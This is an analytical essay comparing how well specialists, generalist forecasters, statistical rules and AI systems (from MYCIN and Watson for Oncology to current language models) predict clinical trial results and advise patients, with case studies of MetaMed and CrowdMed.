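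The oncologists had a good idea of the overall success rate. Their average forecast was 34%, and 40% of the trials succeeded. If every oncologist had said 34% for every trial, their score would have been 0.24 + 0.06², or about 0.244. They did worse because their forecasts varied without following the results. The AUC measures this directly. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5, and the oncologists scored 0.52. Averaging their forecasts improved the Brier score to 0.25 by removing noise, much as Goldberg's formulas improved on his clinicians, but the averages still didn't distinguish the successful trials from the failures.

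This result is less damning than it looks, because the questions were unusually hard. Researchers are supposed to randomise patients only when the profession is unsure which treatment is better, so experts usually can't predict the outcome of a trial in progress. Five trials per specialist is also a very small sample.

The same group got a different result in its next experiment, reported in *The impact of feedback training on prediction of cancer clinical trial results* (Doussau, Kane and colleagues, 2023). They recruited 148 specialists in breast cancer, leukemia and lymphoma. Half of them, chosen at random, first forecast five completed trials and learned how accurate they had been. This training made no detectable difference to forecasts on 25 ongoing trials, where the trained group scored 0.21 and the other group 0.22. That is perhaps unsurprising, since five examples are far less than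 the prolonged practice Kahneman and Klein have in mind. But both groups beat 0.25, and their AUCs were 0.73 and 0.70, so these specialists could tell promising trials from unpromising ones. The claim that cancer specialists cannot predict trials at all rests on the earlier study, and the later one contradicts it.

Neither experiment included generalists, so they show only how well a generalist would have to do to outperform the experts. In the earlier one, someone who knew nothing about cancer could have done so by answering "50%" every time.

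### Superforecasters and domain experts

The best-known claim for human generalists comes from the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers for a four-year forecasting tournament funded by a US intelligence research agency. Most of the questions were about world politics. Each year the project named the most accurate 2% superforecasters. Many people came to believe that superforecasters had beaten intelligence analysts with access to secret information by 30%.

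In *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, written for the consultancy Arb Research, Leech and Yagudin (2022) reviewed the studies they could find. They were 99% confident that top forecasters beat the public and 95% confident that top forecasters beat simple models. They found little evidence that forecasters beat domain experts, and much of it was poor. In some studies the experts had aims other than accuracy, and in others there were too few experts to produce a good average. The best study found that forecasters and health professionals did about equally well. Only one study, an unpublished extension of work by Sell and colleagues, compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters' advantage was about 3%.

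The 30% figure compared forecasts that had been combined in different ways. The winning forecasts came from an algorithm that took the latest estimates of many ordinary volunteers and some superforecasters, gave more weight to people with better records, and pushed the combined result towards 0% or 100%. The analysts had used a prediction market, in which participants trade on outcomes and the price serves as the forecast. When Leech and Yagudin compared the volunteers' prediction market with the analysts', the two groups did about equally well. A reader of their post added that analysts specialise, so some may have been forecasting outside their field, such as an expert on the Horn of Africa predicting the price of the rouble.

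Two executives of Good Judgment, the company that continues the project's work, Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, agree in a reply that there are no data on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst. They stand by the narrower result that the project's best method was 34.7% more accurate than the analysts' market over 139 questions. They add that in the following year superforecasters trading in their own market did about as well as that method, which indirectly supports the broader claim. Even if that claim is right, part of the advantage comes from combining many forecasts, and a patient who consults one adviser does not get that part.

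A more recent comparison was closer to medicine. In 2025 the non-profit Active Site ran a randomised trial with 153 novices to see whether language models helped them with laboratory tasks in molecular biology. Before the results were in, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what share of the novices would complete all the core tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, report these median forecasts:

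| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' accuracy fell between that of the superforecasters and the virologists. Of the 15 most accurate respondents, ten were superforecasters, five were biosecurity experts and none was a virologist. The groups were small, and the differences between them were not statistically significant. The question also suited generalists, because a virologist's knowledge of how to do these tasks may be a poor guide to how often beginners fail at them. Still, this was a direct test against a randomised trial's result, and the specialists in the subject did worst.

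### Language models predicting research results

By late 2025, language models had outperformed the public but not the best human forecasters in general forecasting contests. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives Brier scores, where lower is better, of 0.101 for GPT-4.5 and 0.081 for superforecasters as of October 2025. In the spring 2026 cup on the forecasting site Metaculus, a system built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked 33rd against 1,130 people, and also 33rd against the 54 who had forecast more than three-quarters of the questions. Newer models have since replaced both GPT-4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

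Few of those questions concern medicine. The test closest to medicine that includes domain experts is BrainBench, which Ken Luo, Bradley Love and colleagues at University College London built from pairs of abstracts of neuroscience papers. One abstract in each pair is real, and the other is a copy in which a neuroscientist changed only the results, to something plausible but wrong. According to Neuroscience News' *AI Outperforms Experts in Predicting Study Outcomes*, 15 general-purpose models picked the real abstract 81% of the time on average, against 63% for 171 neuroscientists. The neuroscientists with the most expertise in a pair's topic reached 66%. Further training on neuroscience papers raised one model from 83% to 86%, so most of its ability came from general training. Both the models and the neuroscientists were right more often when they were more confident.

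This is strong evidence that general-purpose models can outperform experts at choosing between two possible results, but nobody in the experiment had to come up with a prediction. The models chose the text that was less surprising given what they had learned, which might reward familiarity with how real abstracts read as well as knowledge of the brain. The comparison was fair because the neuroscientists saw the same two texts, but a physician considering treatments has no finished reports of the outcomes to choose between.

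Clinical trials offer a stricter test because the result may not exist yet when the model makes its forecast, but this is hard to ensure. Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, asked four models whether 675 late-stage cancer trials had run to completion. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, reached an AUC of 0.92. But the registry entries included actual enrolment, which tends to be low in trials that stop early, so they partly revealed the outcome. The models could also recall many of the trials. Given a description without title or number, Claude produced the exact eight-digit registry number for 69% of them. On 136 trials whose status became final after 1 December 2025, with enrolment withheld, its AUC fell to 0.72.

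That is still better than guessing, and memory does not seem to explain Claude's lead over the other models, because the lead was smallest on the trials that only Claude could have seen in training. However, a completed trial is not necessarily a successful one, and lack of benefit was the stated reason for only 16% of the stopped trials in Fezzi's full collection. The Brier score is worth computing because a model can rank trials well and still give poor probabilities. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, another of the four models, ranked the original trials well above chance, with an AUC of 0.77, but it answered 0% or 100% for 85% of them. Its Brier score was 0.223, worse than the 0.193 for always stating the completion rate of earlier trials.

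*CT Open* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested predictions of whether drugs would work, using only trials with no public results before a cutoff date. On whether a treatment would significantly beat its comparator, GPT-5 scored 74% on the trials from summer 2025 and a small neural network trained on past trials scored 68%, where guessing gives 50%. On whether a trial would meet its endpoint, the network scored 68% and GPT-5 58%. GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, so a newer one might do better on both. A more serious limitation is that neither Fezzi nor Wang and colleagues had physicians forecast the same trials. A model's AUC of 0.72 for predicting trial completion can't be compared directly with the 0.70 to 0.73 that cancer specialists scored in the 2023 experiment, because the specialists were predicting success, and on different trials.

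Companies already sell such forecasts. Beasley reports in *AI companies run virtual human drug trials* (2026) that the start-up BioinvestGPT gave Reuters its predictions for several prominent trials before the results were out. It got five of six right, including the failure of a Novartis drug for muscular dystrophy. Fixing the predictions in advance was the right procedure, but someone tossing a coin would get at least five of six right about 11% of the time.

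### From forecasts to advice for one patient

A model might forecast which patients will go into hospital within a year better than diabetes specialists can, but a woman with diabetes who is choosing a treatment needs to know whether four injections a day would make this less likely for her than one. Physicians tend to prescribe four injections to patients whose diabetes is harder to control. Perhaps 15% of those patients go into hospital, against 10% of patients on one injection, even though the extra injections help. A model that had learned this pattern from records would forecast well. But anyone who took its forecasts as advice would choose one injection because patients on it go into hospital less often, when the reason they do is that their diabetes is easier to control.

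Forecasting a randomised trial avoids this problem, because chance decides who gets which treatment. It is therefore the kind of prediction closest to treatment advice. But *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?* (2026) points out that a trial's success depends on its statistical power, its endpoint and the sponsor's strategy as well as the size of the drug's effect. A forecaster could therefore do well by knowing which companies run large trials with easy endpoints. A trial also measures the average effect on the people who enrolled, who may not include many women of 68 with arthritic hands.

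A better forecast helps a patient only if it changes the decision. Suppose four injections are the better plan if they have more than a 50% chance of controlling her blood sugar, and the true chance is 80%. A model that predicts 80% has an expected Brier score of 0.16, and a physician who predicts 60% has one of 0.20. The model forecasts better, but both recommend four injections. Skill at analysing evidence doesn't guarantee good decisions either. *TrialAgentBench* (Clifton, 2026) tested AI agents on simulated drug development, where the true effects are known. The strongest agents analysed trial data nearly as well as a purpose-built analysis. But when they had to decide what evidence to buy and when to stop, the best agent achieved 48% of the value available to a developer who knew the truth, while a simple rule-based developer achieved 58%.

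Meehl pointed out that if a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, someone who knows that he has just broken his leg should overrule it. Such cases can't be very common, or clinicians must be bad at spotting them, since the clinicians in Meehl's studies had more information than the rules and still usually predicted less accurately. The woman's arthritis, which she did not mention to the model, is such a case. The model might well change its recommendation if she told it about her hands, but she would first have to realise that they matter.

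## MetaMed and CrowdMed: advice services built on human generalists

In August 2012 Michael Vassar, who had until recently run an AI research institute, started MetaMed on the premise that careful outsiders could read the medical literature better than physicians do. The company lasted until 2015.

Pogorelc describes MetaMed's service in *MetaMed Offers You a Team of Expert Research Physicians*. A case manager collected the client's medical records and helped the client decide what to ask. Researchers then searched the literature, looked for signs that funding or selective publication had distorted the results, and wrote a report of about 10 pages for the client and a doctor to read together. This usually took two weeks. Most clients had chronic or undiagnosed conditions, and Vassar said the service was for people who had already spent tens of thousands of dollars on medical care and were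 disappointed.

MetaMed's prices started at around $5,000. VentureBeat's *Peter Thiel-backed MetaMed brings personalized health care to the 1 percent* (2013) lists rates of $200 an hour for a senior researcher and $400 for a doctor, so $5,000 would have paid for about 25 hours of a senior researcher's time. One client's bill came to $250,000, according to NHPR's *A New Kind Of Second Opinion* (2013). Harper's *Come With Us If You Want to Live* (2015) gives a higher starting price of $25,000 for a literature review.

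MetaMed had about 20 staff. Its chairman, Jaan Tallinn, had helped build Skype, and its chief executive, Zvi Mowshowitz, was a former champion of the card game Magic: The Gathering. Sarah Constantin, who ran research, was a doctoral student in mathematics. But the company also employed doctors, so it was not a pure test of generalists.

### Why generalists might do better

Vassar argued that physicians have little time and usually no statistical training, and so can't tell which popular hypotheses the evidence supports. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 1% of people have a disease, and that a test detects 90% of cases but gives a false alarm for 9% of healthy people. Of 1,000 people, 10 have the disease and 9 of them test positive, along with about 89 of the 990 who are healthy. A positive result therefore means about a 9% chance of disease. A physician who takes it to mean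 90% will frighten and perhaps treat many healthy people. Someone who knows no medicine can correct this mistake.

An early objection to MetaMed was that hospitals already had UpToDate, a subscription service that summarises the evidence on each condition for doctors. Kwag and colleagues (2016) rated UpToDate among the three best services of its kind. A doctor who misreads a trial can still prescribe the right drug by following a good summary. To be worth its price, MetaMed therefore had to do better than the specialists who write such summaries, not just better than a busy doctor reading alone.

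MetaMed answered that a summary describes patients in general, while its own report concerned one patient. Tailoring a report this way helps only if researchers know which patients respond differently to a treatment, and mostly they don't. In *Personalized Medicine For Real*, a retrospective on the company, Constantin likewise writes that researchers rarely know enough about how genes affect a treatment to improve results by testing for them, and that where they do, doctors often already run the test. Personal circumstances, unlike treatment responses, can be learned by asking the patient. A case manager who asked the woman with diabetes how she lived might well have learned about her arthritic hands, but her physician learned about them too.

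### Constantin's retrospective

Constantin and her colleagues had expected to help patients whose doctors had failed them. She reports that they never saw a clear case of doctors giving the wrong treatment, except when financial hardship had forced a patient to move to substandard care. She now thinks doctors don't often make plain errors in diagnosis or treatment planning. Doctors do make errors in a hurry, such as operating on the wrong leg, but a company selling written reports could do nothing about them.

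This is fairly strong testimony, because she had a strong incentive to find such errors. But it covers few patients. Mowshowitz mentions more than forty cases. If a company examined 40 randomly chosen patients and found no errors, the true rate could still be as high as 7%, at the 95% confidence level. *Crowdsourcing Diagnosis for Patients With Undiagnosed Illnesses* (Meyer, Longhurst and Singh, 2016) cites an estimate that diagnostic errors affect at least 5% of US adults each year, which is compatible with finding none in 40. MetaMed's clients were also far from a random sample. Many were rich and had seen several doctors, who may have corrected one another's mistakes, and MetaMed's team, which lacked medical training, may have overlooked some.

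Constantin thinks MetaMed was "pretty successful" at finding places where standard treatment had fallen behind the evidence. In these cases, doctors were following accepted practice correctly, but large studies pointed to a different drug, dose or threshold for treatment.

Her main regret about expertise is that the company had too little in biology and medicine. She was embarrassed to be a layman, which made her far too reluctant to approach prominent doctors and biologists. She later learned that they work with laymen all the time. She also tried to build an AI system for diagnosis but lost faith in the idea. The answers depended so heavily on how someone framed the problem that each system would have needed an impractical amount of human work beforehand.

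### Her examples against the trials

Constantin gives four examples of treatments where she thinks practice lagged behind the evidence, and trials bear on all of them.

In subclinical hypothyroidism, a blood test shows a raised level of TSH, the hormone that stimulates the thyroid gland, but a normal level of thyroid hormone. Constantin writes that people with this condition benefit from extra thyroid hormone, and that the usual threshold for treatment is therefore wrong.

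The TRUST trial tested this in 737 people aged 65 or over, randomly assigned to levothyroxine (synthetic thyroid hormone) or a placebo. *Thyroid hormone therapy for older adults with subclinical hypothyroidism* (Stott and colleagues, 2017) reported that the two groups did not differ in symptoms or tiredness after a year, and concluded that the drug had no apparent benefit. *L-Thyroxine Therapy for Older Adults With Subclinical Hypothyroidism and Hypothyroid Symptoms* found no benefit even among the 132 participants with the most symptoms. The dose was high enough to affect the blood test, because among 230 participants in *Effect of Thyroid Hormone Therapy on Fatigability in Older Adults*, average TSH fell from 6.2 to 3.1 on the drug. Those taking it were still no less easily tired than those on placebo.

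The trial's screening figures suggest why the treatment can look effective. According to 2 Minute Medicine's *Treatment of subclinical hypothyroidism ineffective in older adults*, investigators screened 2,647 people, and in 1,645 of them TSH had returned to normal without treatment. If those people had been taking the hormone, they and their doctors would probably have credited it with the improvement.

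TRUST was too small to settle whether treatment prevents heart disease, and it included nobody under 65. Specialists already recommend treatment for adults of any age when TSH is 10 or higher, according to *Approach to adult patients with primary hypothyroidism in some special situations*. Constantin's claim therefore matters mainly for milder cases, and it was wrong for older people with mild cases. MetaMed's researchers could have known that the question was open, but not what the trial would find, because the company closed two years before the trial appeared.

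**Allopurinol** prevents attacks of gout by lowering uric acid in the blood, and doctors have commonly stopped at 300 mg a day. Constantin holds that higher doses control gout better. In a randomised trial that Lisa Stamp and colleagues published in 2017, 69% of patients whose doses were gradually raised reached the target level of uric acid, compared with 32% of those who stayed on their usual dose. Having fewer attacks matters more to patients than lower uric acid. Michael Doherty and colleagues reported in 2018 that patients whose nurses raised the dose until they reached the target had fewer attacks by the second year than patients under usual care. The nurses also spent time explaining the disease, which probably made patients more likely to keep taking the tablets, so the higher doses may not explain the whole difference.

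Her reading held up, but the American College of Rheumatology had already endorsed doses above 300 mg in its 2012 guideline. A generalist who recommended them was giving patients the specialists' view when their own doctors had not caught up. That is useful, but it is not evidence that the generalist had better judgment than the specialists.

**Brighter light.** The standard treatment for seasonal depression is half an hour a day in front of a 10,000-lux light box. Constantin writes that this works less well than ultra-bright light. In a 2022 trial, Julia Sandkühler and colleagues randomly assigned 62 patients to a light box or to a very brightly lit room at home for at least six hours a day. Both groups improved considerably and by similar amounts. Constantin's claim lacks support so far, though it may still prove right. Such a small trial could easily have missed a modest advantage, and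 patients in brighter rooms seemed to improve more.

**Mirror therapy.** Some people feel pain in a limb they have lost. The neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran had such patients watch the reflection of their remaining limb, so that the missing one seemed to move. Constantin says quite a few randomised trials have confirmed that this works. In an early trial by Brenda Chan and colleagues (2007), all six patients who used a mirror reported less pain after four weeks, against one of six who used a covered mirror. In a larger trial of 75 patients by Andreas Rothgangel and colleagues (2018), four weeks of mirror therapy did not reduce average pain significantly more than exercises without a mirror. The treatment is cheap and harmless enough to try, but the evidence is weaker than Constantin suggests.

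One of the four readings held up well, one failed in the people who were tested, and two went further than the evidence. Constantin picked the examples as illustrations, so they don't show MetaMed's overall accuracy. Three of them err towards believing that a neglected treatment works, as one might expect from a company that sells the discovery of neglected treatments.

### How MetaMed's clients judged its reports

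Vassar told Harper's that the important thing was to signal that "Reason works", and that MetaMed was "not really about medicine". Demonstrating this publicly would have required figures on how clients fared, which the founders' accounts don't include.

The remaining evidence is mostly anecdotal. The psychologist Sandor Gardos had seen 80 experts without getting a diagnosis, according to NHPR, and he told the radio programme Here & Now that only MetaMed had helped him. He had a working diagnosis and a treatment, though he was still struggling with his illness. The diagnosis may have been right, but one client's satisfaction is poor evidence of that. MetaMed's chief executive also gives a reason to distrust clients' satisfaction in general.

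Mowshowitz recalls in *The Thing and the Symbolic Representation of The Thing* that it took over a year to realise that clients were judging the reports by whether they seemed expensive and showed visible work, not by whether they would improve the clients' health. One dissatisfied client showed the staff what he or she had hoped to buy, a colourful information packet that was badly out of date and lacked the facts the client needed. MetaMed began to put more effort into layout and into grey-haired doctors who spoke with authority. Mowshowitz believes that the research was good, but concedes that "we will never know for sure".

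He blames the company's failure on customers, most of whom would not pay even when they said they believed MetaMed could find information that might save their lives. A less flattering explanation is that the reports offered little that a good specialist or UpToDate did not. Sales figures can't show which explanation is right, because clients who couldn't judge the reports would have behaved much the same whether the reports were good or bad.

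### CrowdMed

CrowdMed, which launched in 2013, used a crowd of volunteers in place of a research team. *Crowdsourcing health care* (Selby, 2016) recounts that the sister of its founder, Jared Heyman, was ill for almost three years and ran up more than $100,000 in medical bills before doctors identified her rare disease. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Startup Insider*, Heyman complained that medicine relies on a sample of one, a single expert looking at the patient in isolation.

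Patients paid a small fee, answered a long set of medical questions and uploaded their test results. Anyone could sign up as a "case solver". Solvers discussed the case with the patient, proposed diagnoses and bet on which was correct, and an algorithm used the bets to rank the diagnoses. The patient received the ranked list, with the solvers' reasons, to take to a doctor. Patients could also reward the most helpful solvers.

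Combining opinions helps most when people make different mistakes. If nine people estimate a number and their errors are independent, the typical error of the average is a third of one person's. If their errors correlate at 0.5, it is about three-quarters of one person's. CrowdMed's solvers could see one another's suggestions while a case was open, which let them build on good ideas but also made it easier to repeat one another's mistakes.

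Meyer and colleagues analysed all 397 cases that CrowdMed completed between May 2013 and April 2015. The typical patient had been ill for 2.6 years, seen five physicians and incurred $10,000 in medical expenses. Of the 357 active solvers, 58% worked or studied in the medical industry, but only 36 were physicians. Solvers from the medical industry had somewhat higher ratings on the site, averaging 4.8 out of 10 compared with 4.1 for the others. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen solver from the industry would outrank a randomly chosen solver from outside it about 58% of the time. This advantage is small, but CrowdMed had no verified diagnoses on which to base the ratings.

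The main results came from a survey that patients filled in when their cases closed:

| Patients' answers | Share | Number answering |
|---|---|---|
| The solvers' insights led closer to a correct diagnosis or cure | 59.6% | 391 |
| The results will reduce future medical costs | 57% | 92 |
| The results will help regain lost work or school productivity | 38% | 77 |

CrowdMed had designed the survey for business purposes. The answers about costs and productivity are patients' guesses about the future, and nobody systematically collected the patients' eventual diagnoses. The 59.6% is compatible with almost any level of accuracy. If the solvers were right in 30% of cases and all those patients said yes, 42% of the others must have said yes too. If the solvers were right in only 10%, 55% of the others must have. Mowshowitz's experience makes both figures believable. Several of the most common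 suggestions, such as chronic fatigue syndrome and irritable bowel syndrome, also have no definitive laboratory test, so a patient could accept one of them without learning whether it was right.

*The Impact of an Online Crowdsourcing Diagnostic Tool on Health Care Utilization* (Juusola, Quisel and colleagues, 2016), a study funded by CrowdMed, used insurance claims instead of opinions. The researchers invited 445 former users and obtained sufficiently complete claims for 13. These users visited health care providers 1.07 times a month before their cases closed and 0.65 times a month afterwards. The study had no control group, and people tend to seek help when they are at their worst, so the visits might have fallen anyway.

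Juusola and colleagues tried to rule this out by checking whether visits were already declining while the cases were open, and found that they were rising. But solvers often asked patients for new tests, which would produce a rise even if the patients were getting better. Patients may also make fewer visits because they have given up, or more visits because a correct diagnosis has led to treatment. The change in visits did not differ significantly between the nine patients who said CrowdMed had helped and the four who said it had not, though with so few patients only a very large difference would have been significant.

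Even a list of confirmed diagnoses would not have shown that the crowd was better than physicians, because most patients came to CrowdMed after physicians had failed to diagnose them. Physicians are inconsistent from case to case, so a sixth physician would also have solved some of the cases the first five had missed. For a fair comparison, CrowdMed could have sent the same files to a few physicians who had not seen the patients, given them as much time as the solvers, and waited for a biopsy or a genetic test to settle who was right. CrowdMed had hundreds of suitable cases, many more than MetaMed, but Y Combinator's *CrowdMed* page now lists the company as inactive.

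## Computer advice before language models: MYCIN, Watson for Oncology and Babylon

CrowdMed had no confirmed diagnoses to score its volunteers against, but surgeons often get one when they operate on a patient with severe abdominal pain. In 1971 a team at the General Infirmary in Leeds, led by the surgeon Tim de Dombal, used such diagnoses to compare a computer program with the hospital's doctors, and the program was clearly more accurate. Developers later made ambitious claims for programs that recommended antibiotics, chose cancer treatments or advised patients at home, but none of these programs replaced physicians.

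### De Dombal's program for abdominal pain

Abdominal pain suited a computer program because a few diagnoses account for most cases. The program chose among seven, including "non-specific" pain, for which doctors never find a cause. These seven covered about 97% of the patients in the test.

The program used Bayes' theorem, which starts from how common each condition is and adjusts the odds for each finding. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 30 of 80 patients have appendicitis and 50 have non-specific pain. If the pain has moved to the lower right side in 70% of those with appendicitis and 20% of the others, that leaves 21 patients with appendicitis and 10 without. If 60% of those 21 and 10% of the other group also have a rigid abdomen, about 13 and 1 remain, so a patient with both signs has roughly a 93% chance of appendicitis. The calculation assumes that, among patients with the same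 condition, having one sign doesn't make another more likely, which is rarely quite true. The program's actual percentages came from the records of earlier patients, so this was a statistical rule of the kind Meehl reviewed.

Over 11 months the team tested the program on 304 emergency patients, without showing its answers to the doctors treating them. Its leading diagnosis was right for 91.8% of the patients, against 79.6% for the most senior doctor who saw each one. It mistook non-specific pain for appendicitis 6 times, compared with 27 times for the senior doctors. The senior doctors had an advantage, because they often saw a patient hours after a more junior surgeon had recorded the findings for the computer, and by then the signs were clearer.

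Most of the final diagnoses, apart from non-specific pain, came from operations rather than anyone's opinion, so the test could show that the program was better than the doctors. But it was better only at weighing the findings, which a doctor still had to collect by questioning the patient and pressing on the abdomen.

The program did less well elsewhere. In the eight hospitals covered by *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986), it was right in 68% of the cases doctors ran through it. More junior doctors were now collecting the findings, and they often skipped the computer when they thought the diagnosis obvious. Including those cases would have raised the figure to just over 70%.

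Much of the benefit came from a structured paper form. In the hospitals that compared the parts of the system, doctors' first diagnoses were right 45.7% of the time before the project, 56.7% with the form, and 64.8% when they also used the computer. *Systematic reviews of clinical decision tools for acute abdominal pain* (Liu, Wyatt and colleagues, 2006) estimated that a paper checklist would be at least 100 times as cost-effective as a computer program. De Dombal's team had offered the program as an aid, comparing it to a stethoscope. CT scans later let surgeons see an inflamed appendix directly.

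### MYCIN's advice on antibiotics

A group at Stanford University developed MYCIN in the 1970s. It used hundreds of if-then rules to recommend antibiotics for blood infections and meningitis, often before the laboratory had identified the microbe. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, a chapter by its developers, gives the rules' general form: if there is evidence that A and B are true, conclude that there is evidence for C.

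MYCIN worked backwards from the conclusion it was testing. To decide whether a patient might have tuberculous meningitis, it searched for rules that could support that conclusion, found that one depended on how long the headache had lasted, and prompted the doctor for that information. Each rule also had a number for the strength of the evidence. MYCIN combined these numbers, listed the likely microbes and chose drugs to cover them. Its developers could vary the numbers widely without changing many of its decisions.

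In two early evaluations, specialists approved of about 75% of MYCIN's advice, less than the 90% its developers had hoped for. But the specialists knew they were judging a computer, and nobody had measured how often they would approve of one another's advice.

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) dealt with both problems. A physician who did not know MYCIN's rules for meningitis picked ten difficult past cases. MYCIN and eight people from Stanford prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated these prescriptions and the treatment each patient had received, without knowing that any came from a computer.

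| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" | Cases, out of 10, where the treatment missed a treatable microbe |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 0 |
| Five Stanford specialists | 42.5–62.5% (average 55.5%) | 0 or 1 each |
| Specialist in training | 60% | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 3 |

MYCIN outscored the best Stanford specialist by two ratings out of 80. Ten cases are enough to distinguish MYCIN from a student, but not to rank it against good specialists. The ratings were also inconsistent. According to *The Problem of Evaluation*, another chapter by the developers, any two raters disagreed about whether a treatment was acceptable roughly four times in ten. On 22 occasions, a rater gave different verdicts on identical treatments for the same patient.

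A later analysis in the same chapter scored each rater's own prescriptions by the other raters' verdicts where possible. The raters averaged 70%, and half of them did better than MYCIN. The program therefore performed about as well as specialists, which was remarkable in 1979, but the study doesn't show that it was better.

Doctors never used MYCIN in routine care. According to *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, a consultation could take half an hour to an hour, and doctors had to type in laboratory results that other Stanford computers already held. The developers dropped their plan to test it on hospital wards. They stopped updating its medical knowledge in 1978, and new antibiotics soon made its advice out of date.

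Neither MYCIN nor de Dombal's program was general-purpose. MYCIN grew out of an earlier chemistry project that emphasised specialised knowledge over general problem-solving methods, and its rules came largely from infectious disease specialists. Its developers also produced EMYCIN, a version without the medical rules. EMYCIN could reason in the same way about other subjects, but it could give no advice on a subject until someone supplied the rules for it. This counts against the pure-reasoning claim, at least for programs that reason as simply as MYCIN did.

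Outside its specialty, MYCIN lacked knowledge that most adults have. *Major Lessons from This Work* reports that the computer scientist John McCarthy told MYCIN that a sample of amniotic fluid had come from a male patient, and the program accepted this. The two programs show that a computer can match or outperform doctors on a problem that people have already narrowed down for it, but they provide little evidence about an adviser that must first work out what kind of problem a patient has.

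### Watson for Oncology

IBM's Watson became famous in 2011 by beating two champions at the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, which covers almost any subject. IBM later sold a cancer product under the same name. According to Low (2018), IBM's chief executive predicted in 2017 that Watson would handle diagnosis and treatment for most of "what causes 80% of the cancer in the world".

Watson for Oncology was much narrower than the quiz player. A doctor entered a patient's details, and it listed treatments with supporting research. Specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York had been training it since 2012. According to KQED, a couple of dozen physicians there could enter their own recommendations. Low notes that the hospital didn't use the product to treat its own patients. IBM typically charged $200 to $1,000 per patient.

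According to Advisory Board's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals* (2018), IBM said that the recommendations drew on data from real patients and that 230 hospitals used the product. But internal IBM documents obtained by the medical news site STAT attributed the unsafe and incorrect recommendations to training on a few hypothetical patients and on the preferences of a few specialists, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *IBM’s Watson recommended ‘unsafe and incorrect’ cancer treatments, STAT report finds*.

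Hospitals mostly tested Watson by measuring how often it agreed with their own cancer specialists. S. P. Somashekhar and colleagues at Manipal Hospitals in Bengaluru, India, reported in 2018 that it agreed with their specialists on 93% of 638 patients with breast cancer. Agreement was 49% in a South Korean study of colon cancer and 12% for stomach cancer in a Chinese study. Since Watson had learned the preferences of one New York hospital, these figures partly measured how closely local practice resembled that hospital's. Korean and Chinese oncologists, for instance, often prescribe S-1, a drug that American oncologists don't use.

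### Why concordance cannot show superiority

An IBM sales representative said that Watson could identify "even new approaches" to cancer care, according to KQED. A new approach is one that the experts don't already recommend, so a concordance study would count it as an error even if it saved lives. MYCIN's developers had acknowledged the same problem in their own scoring, which counted its advice as correct whenever it agreed with the experts, even if both turned out to be wrong.

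Suppose that specialists choose the best treatment for 80 patients out of 100, and that a computer agrees with them on 93. On those 93 the computer and the specialists are either both right or both wrong, so only the other seven can separate them. If the computer is right about all seven, it is right for 87 patients in total. If the specialists are right about all seven, the computer is right for only 73. In general, if the specialists' accuracy is e and concordance is c, the computer's accuracy a must satisfy

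e − (1 − c) ≤ a ≤ e + (1 − c)

Concordance therefore limits how far apart the two can be but doesn't show which is better. A figure of 93% is fairly reassuring to a hospital that wants to copy its specialists' judgment. But an adviser that is much better or much worse than the specialists has to disagree with them often. The woman with diabetes has a model and a physician who disagree about her, and knowing that they would agree about most other patients wouldn't show her which is right.

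In the Bengaluru study, Somashekhar and colleagues compared Watson's advice with the original decisions of the hospital's specialists and found that the two agreed on only 73% of patients. The specialists then reconsidered the cases of disagreement without seeing Watson's advice, and agreement rose to 93%. Many of Watson's apparent errors disappeared because the specialists had changed their minds. New treatments and guidelines had appeared since the original decisions, so the rise doesn't show that Watson's advice would have been better than theirs at the time.

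A better test would focus on the cases where Watson and the specialists disagreed, of which about 45 remained in Bengaluru. If someone could establish the better treatment in each case, Watson would have to be right in at least 30 to make chance an unlikely explanation. Investigators usually can't tell which treatment would be better for a single patient, so they would have to assign patients at random to Watson's choice or the specialists' and compare how long they lived.

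Concordance also gives a harmless difference in practice the same weight as a dangerous mistake. *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM's Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds* (Morris, 2018) recounts that the IBM documents, from 2017, described "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". In STAT's best-known example, a man with lung cancer was already bleeding severely, and Watson recommended a drug that can cause fatal bleeding. The New York hospital said this was probably a test case, not a real patient. STAT found no deaths from the bad advice, according to Healthcare Dive, but the concordance studies were not designed to detect deaths.

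IBM eventually stopped selling Watson for Oncology. In 2022 it sold much of its health data business to the investment firm Francisco Partners. Watson's failure is weak evidence about today's general-purpose models, because a small group of specialists taught it which treatments to favor.

### Babylon Health

The London company Babylon Health offered advice directly to patients. Its chatbot asked about their symptoms, then suggested possible causes and how urgently to seek care. Like de Dombal's program, it calculated probabilities, using a large network that linked diseases, symptoms and risk factors. But patients had to supply the information themselves, with no doctor to examine them.

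In June 2018 Babylon announced that its AI had scored 81% on questions like those in the examination for British general practitioners, where the average pass mark over five years was 72%. The company presented this as evidence that its AI was on a par with human doctors. The Royal College of General Practitioners, which runs the examination, objected that Babylon had used revision materials, which might not be representative of the real questions. The pass mark was also a low standard of comparison, because most candidates who qualified presumably scored above it.

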